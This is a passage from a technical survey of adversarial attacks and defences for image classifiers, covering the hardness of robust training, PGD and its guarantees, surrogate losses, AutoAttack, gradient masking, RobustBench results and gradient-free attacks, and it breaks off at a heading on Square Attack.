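Training a robust network looks harder than attacking one. The attacker has to find one perturbation that works, while the trainer has to find weights for which no perturbation works. Marro and Lombardi prove that the trainer's problem is complete for the class Σ₂ᴾ, even if the network has to be robust on only one image. Σ₂ᴾ contains the problems that would be in NP if a computer could answer any NP question in a single step. Most theorists believe it is strictly larger than NP.

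A network that gives the same answer to every input is perfectly robust, so the trainer's problem would be trivial if any weights were allowed. The formal version therefore restricts which weights are valid, and the proof uses the adjustable weights to represent variables in a logical formula. Marro and Lombardi think the gap between the attacker's problem and the trainer's helps explain why attackers keep breaking new defences. It may, but a trainer who only wants robustness on most images is solving a different problem from the one in the theorem.

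### Why hardness does not settle the question

An NP-completeness proof rules out a fast method that works on every network. The networks in these proofs encode logic puzzles, and Marro and Lombardi acknowledge choosing them without regard to how likely they are to arise naturally. Trained networks may be much easier to analyze. Katz and colleagues tested their solver on 45 networks from a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs. The ReLUs in each network can be active or inactive in about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, yet the solver proved several properties of these networks, partly because it could ignore many of the ReLUs. Exact solvers still take exponential time on some inputs, and Kaulen and colleagues describe difficult cases as often infeasible within a reasonable computing budget.

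PGD may also find an error on nearly every vulnerable image even if no one can guarantee that it will. Marro and Lombardi ran seven simple attacks, including PGD, on small networks with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, some PGD-trained. They then used an exact solver to compute the true distance to the nearest error. The smallest distance any attack found was on average 4.1% larger than the true distance on MNIST and 2.2% larger on CIFAR-10. Errors in these networks were evidently much easier to find than in the worst case. But the comparison leaves out about 12% of the MNIST images and 16% of the CIFAR-10 images, for which the solver did not find the exact distance, and attacks may do worst on those images.

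The theorems also give no reason to prefer another attack to PGD, because they apply to every fast method, including random search. They are not enough to show that a network is safe in the way an encrypted message is, an analogy that Mądry and colleagues drew. Cryptography needs problems that are hard for almost every randomly chosen key, while NP-completeness shows only that some networks are hard to attack. Marro and Lombardi point out that a result about typical networks would need assumptions about the data and the learning algorithm, and that such proofs are still very difficult to obtain.

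### Where gradient ascent has a guarantee

The worst case is easiest to find for linear classifiers. With two classes and an ℓ∞ limit, a single FGSM step finds it exactly. With more classes, each wrong class has its own weights, so the attacker needs a separate step for each.

*Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* proves that, for networks with a hidden layer, projected gradient ascent gets close to a local maximum, though not necessarily the highest one, in a polynomial number of steps with high probability. Inside the threat set, here an ℓ2 ball, the gradient never vanishes, so the attack keeps climbing until it reaches the surface. The surface has no saddle points where it could get stuck. The theorem requires random, untrained weights, a squared-error loss, a small ε and a hidden layer whose width grows like d^{5/2}, where d is the number of pixels. For MNIST,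 this means roughly 17 million neurons, up to a constant factor.

In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora (2023) compare PGD with the best possible attack. They study two-class networks with one hidden layer of leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a slope α instead of replacing them with zero. The threat set is an ℓ2 ball of radius ν. Let z be the network's output, with its sign chosen so that positive means correct. Cross-entropy is then log(1 + e^{−z}), but they have the attack maximise −log(1 + e^{z}) instead, which they call the reflected loss.

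Both losses rise as z falls, so the same perturbation maximizes both, but their gradients differ in size. If z is 10, the slope of cross-entropy is about 0.00005 and that of the reflected loss is close to 1. An attack that uses cross-entropy and takes steps proportional to the gradient therefore hardly moves on a confidently classified image. Mianjy and Arora attacked an ordinarily trained network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s. Under ℓ2 PGD, its error was 0.3% with cross-entropy and 25.6% with the reflected loss. Under ℓ∞ PGD, it was 3.3% with cross-entropy and 28.6% with the reflected loss. FGSM gave 23.6% with either loss, and the basic iterative method, which repeats FGSM in smaller steps, gave 28.6% with either.

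The guarantee compares p_PGD, the probability that the network gives to the wrong class at the point PGD finds, with p*, the same probability at an allowed perturbation that causes an error by a margin of at least β. After T steps of size η,

$$p^{*} \;\le\; 2\,p_{\text{PGD}} + \frac{4\nu^2}{\eta T}$$

Because p* is at least ½, a long enough run must reach a probability of about ¼ or more. If it stays well below that, the failed attack amounts to a proof that no error with margin β exists.

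The theorem requires a large β, at least 2ν(1 − α)κ√m, where m is the number of hidden neurons and κ is the size of the output weights. Margins are measured after scaling the network's hidden weights to a total length of 1. No allowed perturbation can then change the output by more than νκ√m, so a correctly classified image can't reach an error margin of β unless α is at least ½. On correctly classified images, the theorem is therefore informative only for networks that are fairly close to linear, which excludes ordinary ReLU networks, where α is 0.

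Mianjy and Arora use this guarantee to show that PGD training works on data that a flat boundary separates with a margin greater than ν. The trained network then rarely has errors of margin β, whatever its width. They note that such data doesn't require a neural network. They also explain that they could not set β to zero because the time needed to find the best perturbation can grow without limit if that perturbation only just causes an error. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) reports a similar pattern on MNIST, where PGD succeeded less often on vulnerable images as the smallest change that causes an error approached ε.

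Other theorems about adversarial training take the attack as given. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2019) proves that training a wide enough network brings its loss under the training attack close to the best achievable robust loss. The theorem holds for any attack, even one as weak as FGSM, so a low loss under that attack does not rule out errors the attack misses.

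### A maximum that PGD misses

A small example shows how gradient ascent can work exactly as intended and still miss an error. Let a single pixel change by δ, anywhere from −1 to 1, and let the loss be

$$L(\delta) = -1 + 0.5\,|\delta - 0.3| + t(\delta)$$

The function t is zero outside the interval from 0.28 to 0.32 and rises in a straight line from each end to a height of 2 at 0.3. The network makes an error whenever L is positive. A few ReLUs can compute t exactly.

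Outside the tent, the loss rises with distance from 0.3. A run that starts to the left of the tent ends at δ = −1 with a loss of −0.35, and one that starts to the right ends at δ = 1 with a loss of −0.65. Both endpoints are local maxima, and the network is correct at both. At 0.3, the loss is +1 and the network is wrong. The tent covers 2% of the range, so 100 random starts would all miss it about 13% of the time.

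With more pixels it becomes much harder to hit. Take four pixels, average their V-shaped terms and combine their tents t₁ to t₄ in one more ReLU:

$$L = -1 + \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} 0.5\,|\delta_i - 0.3| + \max\big(0,\; t_1+t_2+t_3+t_4-6\big)$$

The peak is still +1. But the last term is zero unless all four pixels are inside their tents at once, so the spike fills less than 0.02⁴ = 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ of the box. A hundred thousand random starts have less than a 2% chance of hitting it. Runs that miss it end at corners of the box, where the loss takes only five values, from −0.65 to −0.35. A histogram of the results would show a narrow, low cluster with no outliers, much like those Mądry and colleagues published for their PGD-trained networks.

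An exact method would easily find this spike. Each pixel's range splits into four intervals on which the terms are linear, giving 256 boxes, and the last ReLU can at most double the number of cases. The same construction with 784 pixels would have about 10⁴⁷² boxes, too many to check individually.

None of this shows that trained networks contain such spikes. The spike here is very steep, with a slope of 100 in the one-pixel version, and it is not obvious why ordinary training would produce it. But if one did arise, PGD training would do little to remove it, because the training attack would almost never reach it.

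### When a higher loss is not an error

In that example the loss is positive exactly when the network makes an error. Cross-entropy, however, can be higher when the network is right than when it is wrong. Suppose a network with seven classes gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 at one allowed perturbation, and each of the six others 0.10. It classifies the input correctly, with a cross-entropy of −ln 0.40, or 0.92. At another perturbation it gives the correct class 0.45 and a single rival 0.55, so it misclassifies the input, but its cross-entropy is only 0.80. An attack that maximises cross-entropy over these two perturbations will return the first and miss the error.

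Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that the mismatch grows with the number of classes. When K classes are almost tied, the loss is about ln K, so a narrowly correct answer among a thousand almost tied classes can have a loss of 6.9, while a narrowly wrong answer with only two classes close has a loss of about 0.69.

They also show that this can happen in a linear classifier with two inputs and three classes, whose scores are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The input (0, −1) belongs to the first class, and the attacker may move it by up to 0.8 in ℓ2.

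| Change to the input | Scores | Cross-entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.8), which maximises cross-entropy | 0.20, 0, 0 | 0.97 | Correct |
| (0.57, 0.57), which maximises the third class's lead over the first | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.92 | Error |

More steps or restarts would not help here, since the attack has already found the exact maximum of the wrong quantity.

If the true maximum of cross-entropy over the threat set is below 0.69, the set contains no errors. Robey and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that using a surrogate loss in adversarial training "voids all guarantees" of robustness. Their own inequality, which bounds the error from above by the surrogate loss, gives the same kind of guarantee. When the maximum is higher, a high loss doesn't imply an error, so an attack can miss errors and overstate robustness, and training can focus on harmless perturbations.

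### Different objectives for attacker and defender

In the usual min-max objective, the attacker and the defender fight over the same quantity, so whatever one gains the other loses. Game theorists call this a zero-sum game. Robey and colleagues give the two sides different objectives:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, x+\delta^{*}, y)\big], \qquad \delta^{*} \in \arg\max_{\delta \in S}\; \max_{j \ne y}\; \big(z_j(x+\delta) - z_y(x+\delta)\big)$$

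The attacker maximises the lead of the highest-scoring wrong class j over the correct class y, and the defender minimises cross-entropy at the perturbation this attacker finds. The paper's reason for using different objectives is that lowering an upper bound on the error rate helps the defender, but raising one does not necessarily help the attacker. Leaving ties aside, the largest lead is positive exactly when an adversarial example exists, so the attacker's new objective is equivalent to finding one. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes the paper as a chapter, makes the same argument.

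Their attack, BETA, runs gradient ascent once for each wrong class and keeps the perturbation that gives a wrong class the largest lead over the correct one. It has to try every wrong class because the runner-up may not be the best target. Mianjy and Arora give an example in which three classes have scores 2x₁, x₁ and 10x₂, which are 2, 1 and 0 at the input (1, 0). If the input can move by up to 0.3 in ℓ2 distance, the second class can never overtake the first, but raising x₂ by 0.3 gives the third a score of 3 and puts it in the lead.

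A better objective does not make the search easier. A wrong class's lead can also have many local maxima, and if the loss in the tent example were such a lead, BETA would miss the spike just as PGD does.

Robey and colleagues tested BETA on nine leading CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255. With 30 steps and no restarts, it came within 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack and ran about five times faster. But one of AutoAttack's component attacks, a targeted attack that also uses a margin-type loss, matched or slightly beat BETA on all nine networks with the same number of steps, so the experiment supports attacking margins more than BETA in particular.

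They then trained networks on BETA's perturbations. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the best point in training and at the end. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

| Training attack | Unaltered images, best | Under APGD, best | Under APGD, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7% | 44.4% | 42.6% |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.0% | 41.4% | 41.0% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
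| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

With ten steps each, PGD and BETA training produce networks that are equally robust at their best. As training continues, the PGD-trained network loses robustness, a problem known as robust overfitting, while the BETA-trained networks lose very little. Robey and colleagues take this as evidence that the surrogate loss causes robust overfitting. But a developer who stops training at the right moment gains little robustness by switching to BETA, and has to run nine attacks on every image instead of one.

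Mianjy and Arora found even less difference on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with the reflected loss, aimed at the most likely wrong class, and compared them with networks trained on ordinary PGD attacks at the same ε of 8/255. When training used 16 attack steps, accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts was 48.8% for the reflected loss and 48.9% for cross-entropy.

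## Tests with stronger gradient attacks and AutoAttack

Changing the attacker's loss can matter a lot when attacking a finished network, even though it made little difference to those training runs. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked more than 50 networks from 35 papers on robust models. Most papers in the field had relied on PGD or weaker attacks to test robustness, and many had overstated it, some by more than 30 percentage points. Croce and Hein blamed standard PGD's fixed step size and its use of cross-entropy, and designed an attack that changes both. They combined it with two attacks of other kinds to make AutoAttack.

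### Two weaknesses of standard PGD

In standard PGD every step has the same length. Long steps cross the threat set quickly but overshoot near a maximum, and short steps may not get far enough. Croce and Hein ran 1,000 steps of PGD at seven step sizes, from ε/100 to 2ε, on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues and those of TRADES. TRADES is a close relative of PGD training that penalises differences between the network's outputs on an image and on its perturbed version. The loss stopped rising after a few steps except at the smallest step sizes, which gave no better final result. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength. The best step size also varied between networks.

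The trouble with cross-entropy is visible in its gradient. Write p_i for the probability that the network gives class i, and z_i for its score, or logit. Then

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i$$

When p_y is very close to 1, every coefficient in this formula is close to 0, and the computer can round the gradient to zero. Under an ℓ∞ limit, PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so it can work with a tiny gradient, but a zero gradient leaves the pixels where they are. For example, if the correct class scores 110 more than every other class, the other probabilities are about e⁻¹¹⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁸, which is too small for the usual 32-bit format. Dividing all the scores by 10 would leave every classification unchanged but raise the other probabilities to about 0.00002, and PGD could work normally.

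Croce and Hein divided the logits of another group's CIFAR-10 network by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and ran 100 steps of PGD each time. With the original logits, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Rescaling alone gave a much more accurate estimate of the network's robustness. A network can end training with very large logits without anyone intending it, and it will then look robust to PGD whether or not it is.

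### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD, also called APGD, leaves the user only the number of steps to choose. It begins with steps of 2ε, long enough to carry a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. At each step it first computes an ordinary PGD update, z, and then mixes in some of its previous movement:

$$z^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^{k} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{k}))\big)$$

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^{k} + 0.75\,(z^{k+1} - x^{k}) + 0.25\,(x^{k} - x^{k-1})\big)$$

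Here η is the current step size and Π returns the result to the threat set. The last term, called momentum, keeps the attack from changing direction too abruptly while its steps are long.

At certain checkpoints the attack decides whether to halve η. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. Auto-PGD halves the step size in either of two cases:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
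2. The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, the attack returns to the highest-loss point it has found and continues from there. Because the first checkpoints are far apart, it explores the threat set for a good part of its iterations before concentrating on one region. With more iterations, it explores for longer, so the loss climbs more slowly at first but ends higher.

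On the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks above, Auto-PGD reached a higher loss than PGD with any fixed step size, with budgets from 25 to 1,000 steps. Croce and Hein then compared it with six versions of PGD on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. Using cross-entropy, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. On most of the other 11, a constant step size of 2ε worked best. PGD with such long steps is closer to a guided random search, so its success suggests that those networks' gradients were of little use.

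### A loss that ignores scale

To deal with large logits, Croce and Hein introduced the Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR) loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{DLR}} = \frac{z_r - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here r is the highest-scoring wrong class. The numerator is its logit minus the correct class's logit, and the denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 10 and the two highest-scoring wrong classes have 8 and 4, the loss is −2/6, or about −0.33. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000, or adding 1,000 to each, leaves the loss unchanged. The loss is positive only when the network makes an error. The denominator also favours perturbations that bring one wrong class level with the correct class while the third class's logit stays lower.

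AutoAttack uses a version that aims at a chosen wrong class t:

$$L_{\mathrm{DLR},\,t} = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac12\,(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)})}$$

The new denominator keeps the loss from becoming constant. With the old one, if the target were the third-ranked class, the numerator and denominator would differ only in sign, so the loss would stay at −1 and the attack would have no gradient to follow.

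The choice of loss mattered more than the step-size schedule. Auto-PGD reduced average accuracy across the 43 networks to 54.00% with cross-entropy and 48.53% with DLR. The most successful version of fixed-step PGD reduced it to 54.84% and 50.47%, respectively. Carlini and Wagner's loss, which is DLR without the denominator, did nearly as well as DLR on average, but on single networks it was up to 21 points worse and never more than 5 points better. Targeting specific classes also helped. On 35 of 36 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet, one run at each of nine wrong classes found more errors than five untargeted runs from random starts, in one case by 12.5 points.

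### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order and passes on to each one only the images that have survived so far:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, for 100 steps at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
3. FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), also at nine wrong classes.
4. Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients.

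FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error, rather than the highest loss inside the threat set as PGD does. It treats the logits as linear around the current point to estimate where the boundary between the correct class and the target class lies. It moves to that estimated boundary, pulls the result back towards the original image, and repeats, keeping the smallest successful change. The attack succeeds if that change is within the limit. FAB needs gradients of the logits but not a surrogate loss, so it can work on some networks where attacks using cross-entropy fail.

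An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks breaks it. Different attacks may succeed on different images, so accuracy under all four can be much lower than under any one of them. On one CIFAR-10 network, the four attacks run separately left accuracies of 59.09%, 33.61%, 31.19% and 64.22%, while the combined accuracy was 29.35%.

### Results on published networks

Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic networks, which always give the same output for the same input. For all but one of them, AutoAttack found a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8. The exception was a network from Qin and colleagues, for which AutoAttack found an accuracy 0.03 points higher. Their original evaluation had used an attack that needed far more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 steps.

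The size of the drop depends heavily on the training method. The first table covers CIFAR-10 networks trained with PGD or a close variant, under a limit of 8/255 or, for TRADES, the slightly smaller 0.031. The middle columns show the results for each version of Auto-PGD alone.

| Training method | Reported accuracy | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
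| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.04% |
| PGD training, stopped early | 58% | 57.00% | 53.43% | 53.42% |
| TRADES | 56.43% | 55.28% | 53.10% | 53.08% |
| Adversarial training with pre-training | 57.4% | 57.23% | 54.94% | 54.92% |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 62.5% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 59.53% |

Croce and Hein list the 47.04% figure for the network of Mądry and colleagues, whose own paper reports 45.8% under their strongest PGD attack. AutoAttack lowered accuracy only 1.8 points below that 45.8%. Tashiro and colleagues had already brought PGD within half a point of AutoAttack's figure by using better starting points.

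The second table shows four methods that changed the training procedure more substantially, again on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Training method | Reported accuracy | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible adversarial learning | 57.23% | 56.64% | 35.93% | 34.22% |
| Feature-scattering adversarial training | 60.6% | 64.42% | 37.29% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation training | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 36.45% |
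| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 26.93% |

These four networks lost between 23 and 40 points. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy gave roughly the figures their developers had reported, so a better step size alone would not have exposed the problem, but changing the loss did. All four had seemed more robust than networks trained with plain PGD but turned out to be less robust.

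The conjecture of Mądry and colleagues holds up fairly well on the first group. Auto-PGD and FAB both follow gradients, so the conjecture covers them, and they caused errors on only a few more images in every hundred. Nobody found a gradient attack that came close to undoing the robustness of these networks, though someone who counts three points as a significant improvement could call this a failure of the conjecture.

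The second group shows that a network can pass a PGD test and still be vulnerable to other gradient attacks, which is a finding about PGD as a test rather than as a training method. When training lowers the loss at the points PGD finds, and the developer changes little else, the resulting robustness mostly survives better attacks. If the developer changes the procedure, a good result under PGD may show only that PGD no longer works as an attack on that network. The method's name doesn't distinguish these cases, since all four methods are described as adversarial training or learning. The grouping is not a controlled experiment, and the networks also differ in size and training data.

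One pair of networks comes closer to a controlled comparison. Both use a different training loss in place of cross-entropy, but only one uses adversarial training. That network had a reported robust accuracy of 55.0%, which AutoAttack lowered to 43.48%, about the same as for plain PGD training. The other network's accuracy fell from a reported 31.4% to zero. The new loss apparently made adversarial examples harder to find without making the networks more robust.

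PGD-trained networks lost more accuracy under AutoAttack on datasets with more classes. On CIFAR-100, an early-stopped network fell from a reported 28.1% to 18.95%, but Auto-PGD with cross-entropy already lowered it to 20.57%, so the original test was probably weak. On 1,000 ImageNet images at 4/255, a network from a public software library fell from 33.38% to 27.6%. The targeted DLR attack lowered accuracy 3.3 points further than the cross-entropy attack did, which is more than half the total drop. That fits Robey and colleagues' argument that cross-entropy becomes a worse guide to errors as the number of classes grows.

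### Gradient masking and logit pairing

Besides large logits, gradient masking can come from the sharp curvature that accompanies catastrophic overfitting. Some defences round their inputs to a few levels, which makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, and others solve an optimisation problem for each image they classify, so the gradient takes a great deal of computation. A defence called k-winners-take-all keeps only the k largest activations in a layer, so the output jumps whenever the set of winners changes. Its developers reported 52.4% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. The two Auto-PGD attacks reduced this to 39.99% and 32.34%, and the full AutoAttack reduced it to 18.50%. FAB caused no errors beyond those the network already made on unaltered images.

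Randomness in a network can also hide errors, because each gradient points in a slightly different direction. Croce and Hein attacked networks with random components by averaging 20 gradients at every step of Auto-PGD. They found lower accuracy than the developers had reported in all nine evaluations, and the difference was more than 10 points in seven of them. For one network, the developers had reported 52.8% accuracy, and Croce and Hein measured 26.3%.

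Logit pairing is an instructive case because it began with PGD training and added only one term. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained on a mixture of clean images and PGD examples. They then added a penalty for any difference between the logits f(x) of an image and those of its perturbed version x̃:

$$J(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\|f(x_i) - f(\tilde{x}_i)\big\|_2^2$$

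J is the ordinary loss on a batch of m images, and λ sets the penalty's strength. On ImageNet, with pixel changes of up to 16/255, logit pairing raised accuracy under the strongest attack tested from 3.9% to 27.9%. The attacks targeted particular wrong classes and took at most ten steps. Later the same year, Mosbach and colleagues showed that logit pairing can make gradient-based attacks miss adversarial examples. Croce and Hein cite that work as evidence that PGD can seriously overestimate robustness.

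A likely explanation is that the penalty is small whenever the training attack fails to move the network's logits. This can happen because the network is stable across the threat set, or because the loss surface is so uneven that a short attack makes little progress. There was a hint of this in the original results. Kannan and colleagues also tried adding random noise to clean images and pairing the logits of randomly chosen images, usually from different classes. This gave high accuracy under PGD on MNIST and SVHN, even though the network had never trained on an adversarial example. They suspected that the penalty was making the logits smaller, and found that penalising their size directly worked even better on MNIST.

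A penalty of this kind does not necessarily cause masking. TRADES has a similar one, and AutoAttack lowered its accuracy by only 3.4 points. So a developer cannot tell from the objective alone whether masking has occurred. Finding out requires attacking the trained network in a different way.

### How much AutoAttack misses

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. Since then, other researchers have looked for errors it misses and for parts of it that are unnecessary.

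In *Less Is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) switched AutoAttack's components on and off on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On three adversarially trained networks, nearly all of the successful attacks came from the two Auto-PGD components. On one of these networks, the cross-entropy attack broke 28.6% of the images and the targeted attack raised this to 32.2%. FAB and Square Attack added nothing, though they accounted for more than three-quarters of the computation. On a fourth network, whose defence relied on gradient masking, FAB again added nothing, but Square Attack raised the share of broken images from 75.6% to 86.5%.

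Many researchers shorten the test for this reason. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and uses 40 steps instead of 100, and estimates that this raises the measured accuracies by about half a point over the full test. The difference is harmless when comparing similar networks, but the shortened test assumes that they have no unusual masking that the missing attacks would expose.

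One weakness of AutoAttack is its choice of target classes. On CIFAR-10, nine targets cover every wrong class. On ImageNet they cover 9 of 999, and AutoAttack picks the nine with the highest logits. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, argue that the attacker should also consider how quickly each class can catch up. They rank the wrong classes by

$$\frac{z_\ell - z_j}{\|\nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_\ell\|_2}$$

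where ℓ is the class the network currently chooses and j is a possible target. If one class trails by 2 and gains 1 for each unit of change to the image, it needs a change of 2. A class that trails by 6 but gains 5 per unit needs only 1.2, so it is the better target despite its lower logit. For a linear classifier, this rule finds the class that takes the smallest ℓ2 change to reach.

MALT computes the ratio for the 100 highest-scoring classes and runs targeted Auto-PGD on the best nine. In one ImageNet example, it succeeded by targeting the class with the 52nd-highest logit. On nine leading networks for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it broke every image that AutoAttack broke and a few more, lowering accuracy by 0 to 0.07 points more than AutoAttack did. The largest improvement on ImageNet was 0.06 points, or 3 images out of 5,000. MALT was also about five times faster than AutoAttack on ImageNet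 and 3.5 times faster on CIFAR-100. Melamed and colleagues tried ranking all 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of 100 on one network, and accuracy did not fall any further.

Other successors change the loss or the search. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, list attacks that use a network's intermediate layers, choose their starting directions adaptively, or replace the plain gradient with conjugate gradients, which take earlier directions into account. Another, Margin Decomposition, spends its first steps either raising a rival's score or lowering that of the correct class, because the gradient of one may drown out the other. Xie and colleagues keep this two-stage scheme but measure the margin in probabilities:

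$$L_{\mathrm{PM}} = \max_{i \neq y} p_i - p_y$$

They show that the gradient of this loss is a weighted mixture of two cross-entropy gradients, one pointing away from the correct class and the other towards the highest-scoring wrong class. In their tests on 29 leading networks, attacks using this loss outperformed other single attacks. The loss depends on the scale of the logits, so very large logits could in principle defeat these attacks, as they defeat attacks that use cross-entropy.

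### RobustBench and adaptive attacks

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues set up RobustBench, a public leaderboard, to test robust networks all in the same way (*RobustBench*, 2021). *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the leaderboard's standard tool. The leaderboard excludes networks that have generally zero gradients, contain random components, or run an optimisation loop for every classification. Croce and colleagues argue that such defences usually obstruct standard attacks without adding much robustness.

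Because developers might tune new defences to AutoAttack, the RobustBench leaderboard flags results that may be unreliable, invites other researchers to attack the listed networks, and shows the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each. Adaptive attacks, which are designed against a specific defence, are particularly useful here.

For ordinary adversarially trained networks, further attacks have changed very little. RobustBench lists 11 CIFAR-10 networks whose developers combined AutoAttack with MultiTargeted, an attack that aims at each wrong class in turn. This lowered accuracy by between 0.01 and 0.13 points. Defences that add a new component to an existing network have fared worse:

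| Added component | Original network | With the component, under AutoAttack | With the component, lowest accuracy found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, largest network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, smaller network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural-ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features. The adaptive attack on it used Auto-PGD and replaced the suppressing component with a smooth substitute when computing gradients. The neural-ODE defence adds a block that passes features through a differential equation. The adaptive attack on it ran Auto-PGD on the original network and reused the perturbations against the defended one. In all four cases, the component seemed to improve robustness under AutoAttack, but under the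 adaptive attack the network was less robust than the one it was built from.

Most of the networks that remain robust under stronger attacks use plain adversarial training, as in 2020, but they are larger and train on more data. Ranked by the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced, the most robust CIFAR-10 network scores 73.71% at 8/255, compared with 44.04% for the network from Mądry and colleagues. The top network has 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images, and its developers trained it with 300 million synthetic images. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists the leading network at 42.66%, measured with the MALT attack.

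Bunzel (2026, *VanillaBench*) examined the leaderboard in July 2026 and found that its newest network dated from 2024. Bunzel ranks networks by AutoAttack alone, which puts MeanSparse first on every dataset, including ImageNet, where it scores 62.12% at 4/255. Adaptive attacks lowered MeanSparse's accuracy on the two CIFAR datasets, so the ImageNet figure may also be too high.

A stronger attack may still lower any of these figures, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. The tiny gains from MALT and MultiTargeted suggest that existing gradient attacks are close to the best that gradient attacks can do against ordinary PGD-trained networks. The gains are weaker evidence about the true worst case, because most of these attacks maximize similar losses in similar ways and could all miss the same errors. *Evaluating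 the Evaluators* (2025) compares gradient attacks using AttackBench, a benchmark with the same limitation. It scores each attack by how close it comes to the best result that any of them achieved, so an error that they all miss does not lower any attack's score.

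## Tests with attacks that use no gradients

Nearly all the attacks described so far follow the gradient of some loss, so they could all miss an error that no gradient leads to. A search that doesn't use gradients is a more independent check, and it also tests the broader claim by Mądry and colleagues that PGD training protects against all current approaches.

### What the attacker knows

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, sort attacks by the information they need. Gradient-based attacks need access to the network's internals. Score-based attacks need only its outputs, such as the probability of each class, which the attacker collects by querying the network with altered images. Decision-based attacks, also called label-only attacks, need only the class the network picks. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute network, computes perturbations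 on it and tries them on the target.

A transfer attack uses gradients from a substitute network instead of the target, and its failure is especially weak evidence that the target is robust. Uesato and colleagues point out that a perturbation that fools the substitute need not fool the target, however long the attacker searches. They describe a defended network that lost almost no accuracy under a transfer attack although its true robust accuracy was 0%. Transferred perturbations also did less damage than direct PGD in Mądry and colleagues' own tests.

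An attacker who sees scores can estimate the target's gradient instead. Uesato and colleagues use a method called SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation). It draws a random direction v, with an entry of +1 or −1 for every pixel, and queries the network a short distance δ away on either side:

$$g = \frac{f(x+\delta v) - f(x-\delta v)}{2\delta}\; v$$

Here f is the correct class's score minus the highest wrong-class score, which the attacker wants to reduce. If f is roughly linear, each pixel's entry in g equals that pixel's slope plus the slopes of all the other pixels with random signs. These extra terms cancel when the attacker averages g over many random directions. The attacker then steps against the average, projects back to the threat set and repeats. Because δ is not infinitesimal, SPSA can detect changes in f beyond a small flat region where the exact gradient is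 zero.

Uesato and colleagues used this kind of gradient-free search to cut the accuracy of PixelDefend, a defence that cleans up images before classifying them, from 75% to below 10% on CIFAR-10. The accuracy of a denoising defence on ImageNet fell from 75% to 0%. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy stayed close to its original 47%.

That is mildly reassuring, but an estimated gradient can have the same faults as a real one. Brendel and colleagues warn that some robust training methods surround each image with a sharp-edged plateau, where neither the gradient nor a numerical estimate of it is useful to an attacker.

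### Square Attack

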